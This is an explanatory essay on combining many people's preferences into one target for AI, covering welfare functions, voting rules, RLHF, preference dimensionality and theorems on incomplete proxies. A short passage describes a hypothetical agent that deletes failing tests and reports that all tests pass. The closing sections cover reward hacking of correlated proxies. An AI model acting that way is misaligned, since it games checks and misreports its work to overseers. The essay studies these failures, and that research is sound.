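# Combining Everyone's Preferences into One Target for AI: Many Dimensions, Partial Observation

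## What would it mean to give an AI one target drawn from everyone's preferences?

AI alignment tries to make AI systems act as people want. Its methods need some statement of what people want, and people want different things. One proposal is to learn everybody's preferences, combine them into a single target, and build the AI to pursue it. The idea comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges outcomes by how well off they leave people, and developers already use a rough version of it to train ordinary chatbots. The proposal is hard to carry out because people's preferences take very many dimensions to describe and developers can observe only a small part of them.

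Users in many countries might ask the same chatbot whether there is anything wrong with betting on football. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 30,000 people in 25 countries that included a similar question. In Indonesia, 89% of adults called gambling morally unacceptable, compared with 27% in Canada. Views differed about as widely on drinking alcohol, which 83% of Indonesians and 7% of Australians objected to, and on divorce, which 65% of Indians and 5% of Germans objected to. The survey did not ask how a chatbot should answer, and someone who disapproves of gambling may still want an answer that doesn't moralize. Even so, Indonesians and Canadians would probably prefer different replies.

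The developer could build national versions. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes one pilot, for students in Estonia, but it is still built on a single global model. National versions would not end the disagreement either, since more than a quarter of Canadians side with the Indonesian majority, so somebody still has to decide what the model does by default.

### Preferences, utilities and welfare

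Suppose the chatbot can choose among three replies. Reply A advises against betting on moral grounds. Reply B treats betting as an ordinary pastime and explains the odds. Reply C lays out why people disagree and leaves the decision to the user.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another, such as C over A. A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that the ones a person prefers get higher numbers. Representation theorems, the most famous of them by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, some utility function represents them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that real people often do not obey these axioms.

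Here are utilities for three invented users, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Reply B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Reply C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Unless the text names another formula, *welfare* means the average of people's utilities (or their sum, which gives the same order). By that measure B wins, though it leaves User 1 with almost nothing. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) presents this utilitarian formula alongside two others. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, so C wins with 5, against 2 for A and 1 for B. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's utilities, which drops sharply when anyone's utility is low. C wins again, with 5 against about 4.6 for B. These calculations all assume that a 10 for User 1 means as much as a 10 for User 2, which rankings alone cannot establish.

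An *aggregation rule* turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or score. Some rules need no utilities. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, whose ballots can also be applied to the three replies. Nine people rank the replies B, C, A; four rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A.

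- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. (Divide C's 25 by the maximum of 46 and the result, 54%, is its *Borda score*: the chance that a random person prefers C to a randomly drawn alternative.)
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and moves its supporters to their next choice. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
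- Ranked Pairs works from the head-to-head majorities and puts B first.

So three respectable rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of modest requirements unless one person's ranking always decides the result.

Finally, a *value specification* is whatever states the target that developers build an AI to pursue. It can be a reward function, which is a formula that scores outcomes, or a reward model, which is a scoring function learned from data. It can also be prose, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company intends its models to behave. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model judges pairs of outputs against it, which replaces some of the human judging.

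### How RLHF gets from comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way to build a target from many people's judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes it as one part of "post-training", the tuning that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. The other main parts are instruction tuning, which teaches the model to respond to requests, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF starts with a model that can already follow a user's question and has three steps.

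Developers collect comparisons by generating two outputs for the same prompt and asking a *rater*, a person recruited for the purpose, which is better. This method relies on people recognising a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes answers good.

**Fit a reward model.** The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and an output into one number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the *Bradley–Terry model*. For outputs y and y′,

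P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If y scores one point higher than y′, the probability that a rater picks y is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a one-point gap, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks the higher-scored output and 1.31 when the rater picks the other, so choices the model gave a low probability change the scores most.

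**Train the policy.** A *policy* is the rule by which an AI chooses its outputs or actions. In the last step the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward whatever scores well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting policy)

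where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large β lets the policy chase reward hard, and small errors in the scores can then have large effects on behaviour.

When raters disagree because they want different things, fitting a single score is already a form of aggregation, as Halpern and colleagues point out. The usual reading of this procedure instead treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one right answer. If 73% of raters prefer reply B to reply C, the model can score B one point higher, but that gap doesn't show who the other 27% were or how strongly they felt.

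### The proposal, stated exactly

The full proposal asks for more than RLHF delivers. It has three parts:

1. For every person i, infer a utility function u_i over the possible states of the world, s.
2. Choose a *social welfare function* W, which takes everyone's utilities in a state, u_1(s) to u_N(s), and returns one number.
3. Build the AI to follow the policy that makes the expected value of W(u_1(s), …, u_N(s)) as high as possible.

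*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets up the problem with these elements. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, explain the second part more plainly. A social welfare function scores each option open to society, and the option with the highest score is chosen. They also warn that a bad welfare function does harm even if the intentions behind it are good, and that society may have no complete set of preferences for it to express.

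The standard justification for making W a sum or an average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As summarised in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), the theorem shows that if society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, then the social preference must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights.

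AI research added the idea that a machine could learn what goes into the economists' welfare function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had worked since around 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour what reward it seems to be pursuing. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* built on this work to propose a design for AI in general. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary, reproduces the book's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. An assistant built this way might notice whether its owner takes window or aisle seats, and would ask when unsure.

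Russell proposes that the machine weigh everybody's preferences and optimise an average or some other linear combination of them. His reason for including everyone is that an assistant that served only its owner might do terrible things to other people on the owner's behalf, such as hunting an endangered rhino for its horn.

Companies do not necessarily want their products to work this way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports on a public consultation about the Spec, adds that no single set of AI behaviours is ever likely to suit everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the proposal on principle. They would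 instead have many AI systems, each aligned with norms that the people it affects agree on.

### Three senses of "dimension"

A dimension is an independent way in which things can vary. Writers on this subject use the word for three different things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

**The attributes people care about** are dimensions of the options. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to judge chatbot answers to contested prompts. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, they wanted a neutral tone, verifiable facts and some account of the effects on women. One criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant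 Islamic context. The average prompt ended up with about 15 criteria.

Hitzig and colleagues turn such a list into one score by first weighting each criterion, multiplying its mean rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They then add up the weights of the criteria that an answer satisfies and divide by the highest achievable total. Before the division, a criterion with a mean rating of 6 from sixteen people counts for 12, and one with the same rating from one person counts for 6. The researchers call the exercise complex and say their formula is not necessarily the best one.

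**The features a model represents** are also dimensions of the options, but as the model encodes them. A model represents an output by a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the length of the list is the *embedding dimension*. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those numbers. Averaging people's utilities is then the same as averaging their weights, so one list of weights can represent the average utility of a whole population. In an embedding with only two numbers, one for moral caution and one for practical detail, reply A might be (1, 0) and reply B (0, 1). A user with weights (3, 1) prefers A, and a user with weights (−1, 2) prefers B. Their average weights are (1, 1.5), which favours B. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, few of which correspond to such easily named features.

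The dimensions of people's preferences are the axes along which people differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine two groups of users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One group wants a reply that affirms their faith, and the other wants a secular one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and placed each participant on two axes that political scientists had drawn from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. On everyday prompts, participants varied a good deal within each country but little between countries, so nationality may be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot most of the time, even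 though it divides them sharply over gambling.

The number of criteria raters use need not match the number of features in which a model encodes the outputs, or the number of axes along which the population mainly splits. For example, there may be fifteen criteria, thousands of features and two main axes.

### Three kinds of partial observation

Under *partial observability*, a learner or rater sees only part of what matters to the judgment. This happens at three points in alignment.

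**Even an unlimited record of what someone does can fit more than one account of what they want.** In the Bradley–Terry model, this ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same constant to every score changes no predictions. Behaviour that unfolds over time is more ambiguous. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to construct rival reward functions by choosing any function h of a person's situation and adding to the true reward for each action the discounted value of h expected in the next situation, minus its value in the present one. The new function assigns different rewards but predicts exactly the same behaviour. *Identifiability* is the term for whether unlimited data of a given kind would settle what someone's preferences are.

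**The data cover few people and few options.** A reward model has to extend its scores from the outputs raters saw to outputs nobody has rated, from the developers' prompts to everyone else's, and from a small group of raters to the whole population. For its consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people, all of whom could read English, and showed them prompts and replies it had selected. Recruiting more people would not by itself give them more options to judge. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone who has to choose between an apple and a banana cannot show that they wanted a mamey, a tropical fruit that wasn't offered.

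**Raters see only part of what the AI did.** Suppose an AI agent is asked to fix a program and reports that all the tests pass. The rater reads the report and approves. If the agent simply deleted the tests that failed, the rater's sincere approval rewards something they would have rejected if they had seen it. Adding more raters would not correct the mistake if they all read the same report.

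## Why does it take so many dimensions to describe what people want?

Suppose a town asks an AI system to draw up a development plan. The plan has to settle 30 yes/no issues, such as whether to build a tram line, whether bars may open past midnight and whether to keep the old swimming pool. There are 2^30 possible plans, a little over a billion. Each plan can be described with 30 dimensions, but describing a resident's preferences among the plans can take far more, because an opinion on one issue may depend on how the others are settled.

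### Counting the numbers a utility function needs

The simplest kind of resident judges every issue on its own. Give each issue i a weight w_i, positive if the resident wants it and negative if not, and let x_i be 1 if the plan includes it and 0 otherwise. The resident's utility for a plan is then

u(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_30·x_30

Economists call preferences of this form *additive*. Thirty weights describe them completely, enough to rank all billion plans.

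Suppose a resident wants either the swimming pool or a new leisure centre but sees no point in paying for both. Two positive weights would make the plan with both the best, so the utility function needs an extra term for the pair. Thirty issues make 435 pairs, and giving each pair its own term brings the total to 465 numbers. Terms for every group of three would add another 4,060. If each plan can have any utility, describing the resident takes one number per plan, minus one because one plan's utility can be set to zero.

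| Yes/no issues | Additive | With pairwise interactions | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,823 |

If a person's ranking of plans could be in any order, nobody could learn it by asking them. Identifying one ranking of a billion plans takes more than 30 billion yes/no answers, which is nearly a thousand years at one answer a second.

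A person's preferences are *separable* if their ranking of the possibilities on any group of issues doesn't depend on what happens on the others. Additive preferences are always separable. The reverse holds for up to four yes/no issues, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved in 1959 that with five or more, some separable rankings can't be produced by adding up a weight for each issue.

Separability fails in ordinary cases. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes an assistant that asks people about attributes such as the temperature or sweetness of a drink and turns the answers into rules. One person in the user study always wanted cold drinks, and was fine with caffeine in the morning but wanted none after 2 pm. If that person enjoys coffee in the morning, the weight on caffeine has to be positive before lunch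 and negative afterwards, so no single weight can represent the preference. The assistant's rule was to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch, which combines caffeine and time of day.

The standard repair is to treat a combination such as "caffeine after lunch" as an attribute with its own weight, which makes the formula additive again. Hitzig and colleagues' criterion about unrequested religious commentary is one such combination. A reward model that takes a weighted sum of embedding numbers can do the same if the embedding encodes the combination. But the simpler formula requires a longer list of attributes, because each combination adds one.

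A billion is an upper limit. Presumably nobody holds that many independent opinions, and most pairs among the town's 30 issues may not interact at all. But 30 issues is not many, and even the 15 or so criteria that Hitzig and colleagues collected for a typical prompt allow 32,768 combinations of criteria met and missed. The possible answers are far more numerous. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *LoRe* that the number of possible texts is the size of a model's vocabulary raised to the power of the text's length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word-pieces and a text 2,048 word-pieces long, that number has more than 9,000 digits. Any workable method therefore has to assume that preferences have a good deal of structure, and it can find only preferences that fit the structure it assumes.

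### Is there one good behind the many?

Counting shows how complicated preferences could be, but whether they are that complicated depends partly on the philosophical question of whether the many things people care about can be reduced to one.

People seem to want many different things. In his textbook *Ethics*, the philosopher William Frankena listed things that people have thought worth having for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that no simple principle captures such a list and that losing a single item could ruin the whole. In his best-known example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might identify the best possible experience and replay it forever.

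The argument makes two claims. The first is that human values have many parts. Yudkowsky defended this in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). It argues that natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but gave people a collection of separate drives rather than a general wish to spread their genes. The second claim is that the parts depend on one another, so a future with all but one of them might be worth almost nothing. This is a strong form of non-separability, and it does not follow from the first claim. For example, if a person's values are a weighted sum over 30 issues, losing one issue removes only the value that issue contributed.

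Katja Grace's *But Exactly How Complex and Fragile?* (2019) questions the fragility claim by comparing values to human faces. Faces are also complicated, nobody can write down what makes one look right, and small errors make them look wrong, yet image generators learned to produce convincing faces from examples. Values may be learnable in the same way. The comparison is fair for a system that imitates typical cases, but less reassuring for one that searches for the highest-scoring option, because the search can end up far from any example, where a missing attribute does the most harm.

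Some philosophers go further and hold that certain goods have no common unit. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) relies on the *small-improvement argument*. Someone compares a cup of coffee with a cup of tea and finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better coffee would beat the tea. But often the person prefers the improved coffee to the original and still does not prefer it to the tea, so the original drinks were not equal even though neither was better. Chang calls this relation "parity".

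A single utility number per drink can't produce that pattern. If the person prefers neither drink to the other, the coffee and the tea must have the same number, so any improvement to the coffee would make it better than the tea. Two numbers per drink can produce the pattern if the person prefers one drink to another exactly when it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. For example, the coffee could score (5, 2), the improved coffee (5.5, 2) and the tea (2, 5). The person would then prefer the improved coffee to the original but have no preference between either coffee and the tea.

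One objection is that the person can't tell which drink is better. Chang answers that people have some authority over what tastes better to them, so ignorance is an odd explanation. That seems right for drinks, but the argument is weaker for a choice between two careers, where ignorance is a good explanation because much of the outcome is unknown.

Describing what people want could take many dimensions even if one underlying good generated all the variety. The main reply to pluralism is that one good could do this. A hedonist, for example, says that people value friendship, knowledge and novelty because these are pleasant. If that were true, an AI would still have to know what pleases whom, and in which circumstances. In the same way, a company that cares only about profit still has preferences about rents, wages, delivery times and the price of steel, so describing its preferences among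 actual contracts takes thousands of numbers.

A single good would also help because developers who knew what it was could write a short target and leave the AI to work out the details. But people don't agree on one. Pleasure is one candidate, and its usual test case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in.

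Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a bare ranking leaves out people's reasons. Someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible, and integrity may require both honesty and courage. A ranking doesn't record these links. In principle, including reasons could make the description shorter, since a few reasons might explain many rankings. Reasons also matter for measurement. A researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and to find out whether someone values integrity, the researcher must already know to ask about cases where the truth is unkind or a promise is hard to keep.

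### What the surveys and datasets find

Researchers who measure values usually report a small number of dimensions. Some choose the dimensions in advance and ask where people fall on them, and others derive the dimensions from people's answers.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz used both theory and survey data to group people's values. For *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), teachers and students in 20 countries rated 56 values, such as freedom and social order, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz had predicted the main groups by reasoning about what individuals and societies need. He then plotted the values on a flat map so that those with similar patterns of ratings lay close together. Ten groups, including security, achievement and benevolence, formed a rough circle around two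 axes. One axis runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-enhancement to concern for others. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values and found support for the finer division among about 6,000 people in ten countries. The number of dimensions in this research could therefore be 2, 10, 19 or 56, depending on how finely the values are divided.

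Zhang and colleagues placed their survey participants on two axes that came from factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying scores that would explain which answers go together. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker set out the method in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), using ten questions from the World Values Survey on matters such as the importance of God, national pride, abortion and trust in other people. Two factors accounted for about 70% of the differences between the 65 societies in their answers. Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the resulting map of countries further. The data determined the axes only after the researchers had chosen the ten questions and averaged the answers within each country. Averaging hides disagreement between people in the same country, which accounts for most of the disagreement over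 everyday chatbot prompts.

In that survey, Zhang and colleagues fixed the dimensions in advance. They prepared 60 prompts, each with three replies that differed along one of four value dimensions. Two were the Inglehart–Welzel axes, the third was individualism versus collectivism, and the fourth was progressive versus traditional gender roles. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts. This design can show how people vary along the four dimensions, but it can't reveal a fifth. The researchers also released a separate dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. A typical participant had 26 conversations, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so later researchers have more scope to derive their own dimensions.

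Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) also began with a fixed list of attributes in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a widely used dataset of opinions about chatbots. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first rated how important it was to them that a language model be factual, fluent, helpful, safe, creative and so on. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. The list was evidently not exhaustive, because 332 participants wrote something under "other". Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, likewise started from five dimensions with five sub-features each, and used a language model to guess which of them lay behind each human choice.

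*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a later analysis of PRISM, measured twelve features of 29,347 replies and compared them with participants' scores. Seven of the features were meant to match attributes in the survey. The other five, which included length, formatting and the language of refusals, were not mentioned in the survey but were associated with participants' scores at least as strongly. Participants who said an attribute mattered to them did not favour replies that scored higher on the matching text feature, but they did favour replies from models that other participants had judged strong on that attribute. The attributes people name evidently differ from the features they respond to, so a survey of only one of these would miss some of the dimensions of what people want.

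Other researchers derive the dimensions from the choices themselves. They assume that each person's reward function is a weighted mix of a few components that everyone shares, and they learn both the components and the weights. Bose and colleagues did this with PRISM, learning from about four comparisons per person. Their model correctly predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a single reward function shared by everyone. They chose the number of components, from candidates between 2 and 50, that predicted best on data they had set aside.

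In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that adding components beyond six brought little improvement on PRISM. This doesn't show that people differ in only six ways, for two reasons. First, almost no two PRISM participants judged the same replies, so the researchers filled the gaps with judgments from language models simulating users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) later compared simulated users with 530 of the real participants and found that the simulated users were far more alike. Second, the researchers who tested the components always estimated each user's weights from 40 judgments. Each additional component is one more weight to learn from the same 40 judgments, so gains will level off at some point even if people differ in many more than six ways.

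Two studies also raise some doubt about how much these individual weights add. Kirk and colleagues brought the 530 participants back two years after their first ratings and had each of them talk to several models without knowing which was which. A model tuned to a participant's own past ratings did only slightly better than one tuned on everybody's ratings together. Chen and colleagues found that information about the individual improved their predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11. The three studies use different methods, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a gain of eight and a half points from about four comparisons per person looks optimistic beside the other two results. Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between participants, especially in how much they cared about length, but could estimate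 them only poorly from a median of six conversations each.

### Why the low counts do not refute the high ones

Two axes, or six components, may seem to make nonsense of a billion dimensions. But factor analysis counts only the axes along which people differ, and it leaves out whatever they all want. Suppose four residents of the town rate the importance of four things from 0 to 10:

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Average |
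|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathable air | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Quiet streets | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Nightlife | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Gardens | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The analysis starts by subtracting each row's average from its ratings. The row for air becomes four zeros, so it has no effect on the rest of the analysis. (If the analyst uses correlations, air has to be left out, because a correlation divides by the spread of the ratings, which is zero for air.) Quiet streets and nightlife are exact opposites, so they form one axis, and gardens form another. This reduces the four needs to two dimensions, neither of which includes air, the need every resident rated highest.

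A common formula brings the count down further. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures the dimensionality of raters' disagreement by the *participation ratio*,

d = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one axis. Two equally important axes give d = 2. For the four residents the quiet-or-nightlife axis has λ = 72 and gardens have λ = 16, so d = 88² / (72² + 16²), or about 1.4.

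The same thing happens in real data, though less starkly. PRISM participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at only 54.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.3. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the attribute participants cared about much less has more than three times the variance. Schwartz's surveys show a similar pattern. *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), by Schwartz and Anat Bardi, compared average ratings from more than 50 countries and found much the same order nearly everywhere, with benevolence at or near the top and power near the bottom. A map of people's differences would not show that agreement, even though it is a substantial fact about what they want.

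A dimension can also be missing from preference data because the options don't vary along it. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer their survey prompts and looked at sets of four replies, the most that raters usually see. In 60 to 80% of these sets, none of the four replies expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values. The researchers also trained models to favour a particular set of values using PRISM's original replies, and the models barely changed. When they trained for the same values on deliberately varied replies, the fine-tuned models beat the original model in about 70 to 90% of comparisons.

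High counts can also mislead, because options differ in many ways nobody cares about. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State, probably not because Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. The researchers had a language model propose reasons for choosing between pairs of options, then condensed these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, a number they had set beforehand. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the named dimensions captured 14 to 17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, and only 6% among chatbot replies. Even so, in experiments with about 900 people, models confined to the named dimensions predicted choices better than models confined to the same number of random ones, so much of what distinguishes two options may be irrelevant to choosing between them.

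Ten dimensions may be enough to guess which film someone will pick. The town's AI would need to account for what residents agree about as well as what they dispute, because its plan could change both. For example, they all need the air to stay breathable, but a record of how they differ would not show that.

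## What goes wrong when the target leaves some dimensions out?

Leaving air quality out of the target does no harm as long as the AI's plans for the town happen not to affect it. But clean air uses resources that could go elsewhere. Filters cost money, and a row of trees takes up land that could hold a nightclub. An AI that gets credit for nightlife but not for clean air scores higher by trading clean air for nightlife. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such trades end badly.

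### The omitted-attribute theorem

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. The AI pursues a *proxy*, a stand-in for the person's utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The model makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises and the rest stay the same. The proxy behaves the same way for the attributes it mentions.
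- Attributes compete for resources. A continuous function C(s) rises with every attribute of a state s, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible.
- Each attribute has a floor that it cannot fall below.
- The AI keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Suppose air quality were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, because C rises with every attribute. The AI could raise the proxy by using those resources on nightlife, which the proxy includes, so the state would not be final. The argument holds even if the proxy merely omits air quality rather than penalizing it.

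An attribute at its floor may do only limited harm, and a further theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited harm. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). If and only if this holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. Loosely, the condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It typically holds because of diminishing returns, since each further unit spent on nightlife adds less while each further unit taken from the air does at least as much harm as before.

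### Twelve units and four attributes

Suppose an AI divides 12 units of some resource among four attributes, and each attribute is worth the square root of the amount it gets. The best split is three units each, worth 4 × √3 = 6.93. A proxy that leaves attributes out produces a worse one:

| Attributes the proxy mentions | Split that maximises the proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 3.46 |
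| 2 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.93 |

Optimizing an incomplete proxy can raise utility before lowering it. Suppose the proxy includes only the first two attributes and the starting split is 1, 1, 5, 5, which gives a utility of 6.47. If the AI takes equally from the last two, utility rises to 6.93 at 3, 3, 3, 3 and then falls to 4.90. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a model of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and every pair eventually left utility below its starting level. In practice, the omitted attributes are unlikely to be random, because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

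With square roots, the loss is limited because an attribute at zero adds nothing to utility. Suppose instead that each attribute is worth the natural logarithm of its amount, which may be more accurate for necessities such as air or food. Three units of each is still best, with a utility of 4.39. Under the two-attribute proxy, utility is −5.6 when the last two attributes have 0.01 units each and −14.8 when they have 0.0001, and it keeps falling without limit as those amounts approach zero. The loss is still unbounded if the proxy mentions three of the four attributes.

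This example strengthens Yudkowsky's claim that losing one value could ruin the rest. The utility here is a sum with no interactions between attributes, so the claim holds even when values are separable, as long as one attribute's absence is bad enough and an optimiser drives that attribute toward zero.

### How pooling can drop an attribute nobody opposed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled one person and left combining several people's preferences to future work. Their theorems also apply to a group's average utility if, for each attribute, at least one person wants more of it and nobody wants less.

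Suppose 100 residents must divide resources among a tram, parks and step-free access to buildings. Everyone gives the tram and the parks a weight of 5 each. Two residents who use wheelchairs give access a weight of 10, and the other 98 give it 0 because they don't mind either way. The average weight on access is 0.2, so a target that keeps only attributes averaging at least 1 leaves it out. Surveying a random half of the residents could also leave it out, since the sample would miss both wheelchair users about a quarter of the time. An analysis that keeps only the main axes of disagreement would probably drop access too, because its weights have a variance of 1.96, compared with 9 for an issue to which half the residents give a weight of 2 and half give 8.

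The harm from leaving out a dimension again depends on how bad it is to get none of it. With logarithmic value, the split that maximises average utility is proportional to the average weights: 5.88 units each for the tram and the parks, and 0.24 for access. Dropping access changes this to 6, 6 and 0, which gives everyone 2% more tram and park. But the two wheelchair users' utility falls without limit as access approaches zero, and the average falls with it. With square roots, the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, so even a complete target gives access only about 0.01 units and the omission changes very little. In that case, the two residents lose out because the town chose to maximise an average.

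### Are real attributes correlated, or real optimisation mild?

A target that includes parks but not clean air can still protect the air if parks clean it, or if the AI has no way to provide one without the other. The theorem doesn't apply in those cases, because it assumes that the AI can trade any attribute for any other. But if parks and clean air merely tend to occur together in existing towns, the AI can choose a plan that provides a park without clean air, such as a lawn beside a motorway.

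*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines the correlation over the situations that some reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, tends to encounter. In a driving simulation, the policy that exploited the proxy stopped a car indefinitely on an on-ramp. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation gave no warning about it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for policies that stay within familiar situations. With both rewards measured in standard deviations,

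true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(D − (proxy gain)²)

where r is the correlation and D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's situations differ from the reference policy's. Take r = 0.8. A proxy gain of 1 with D = 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2. If the AI pushes the proxy gain to 2 and D rises to 20, the bound drops to −0.8, so there is no longer any guarantee of improvement. In situations the reference policy never reaches, the correlation constrains nothing at all.

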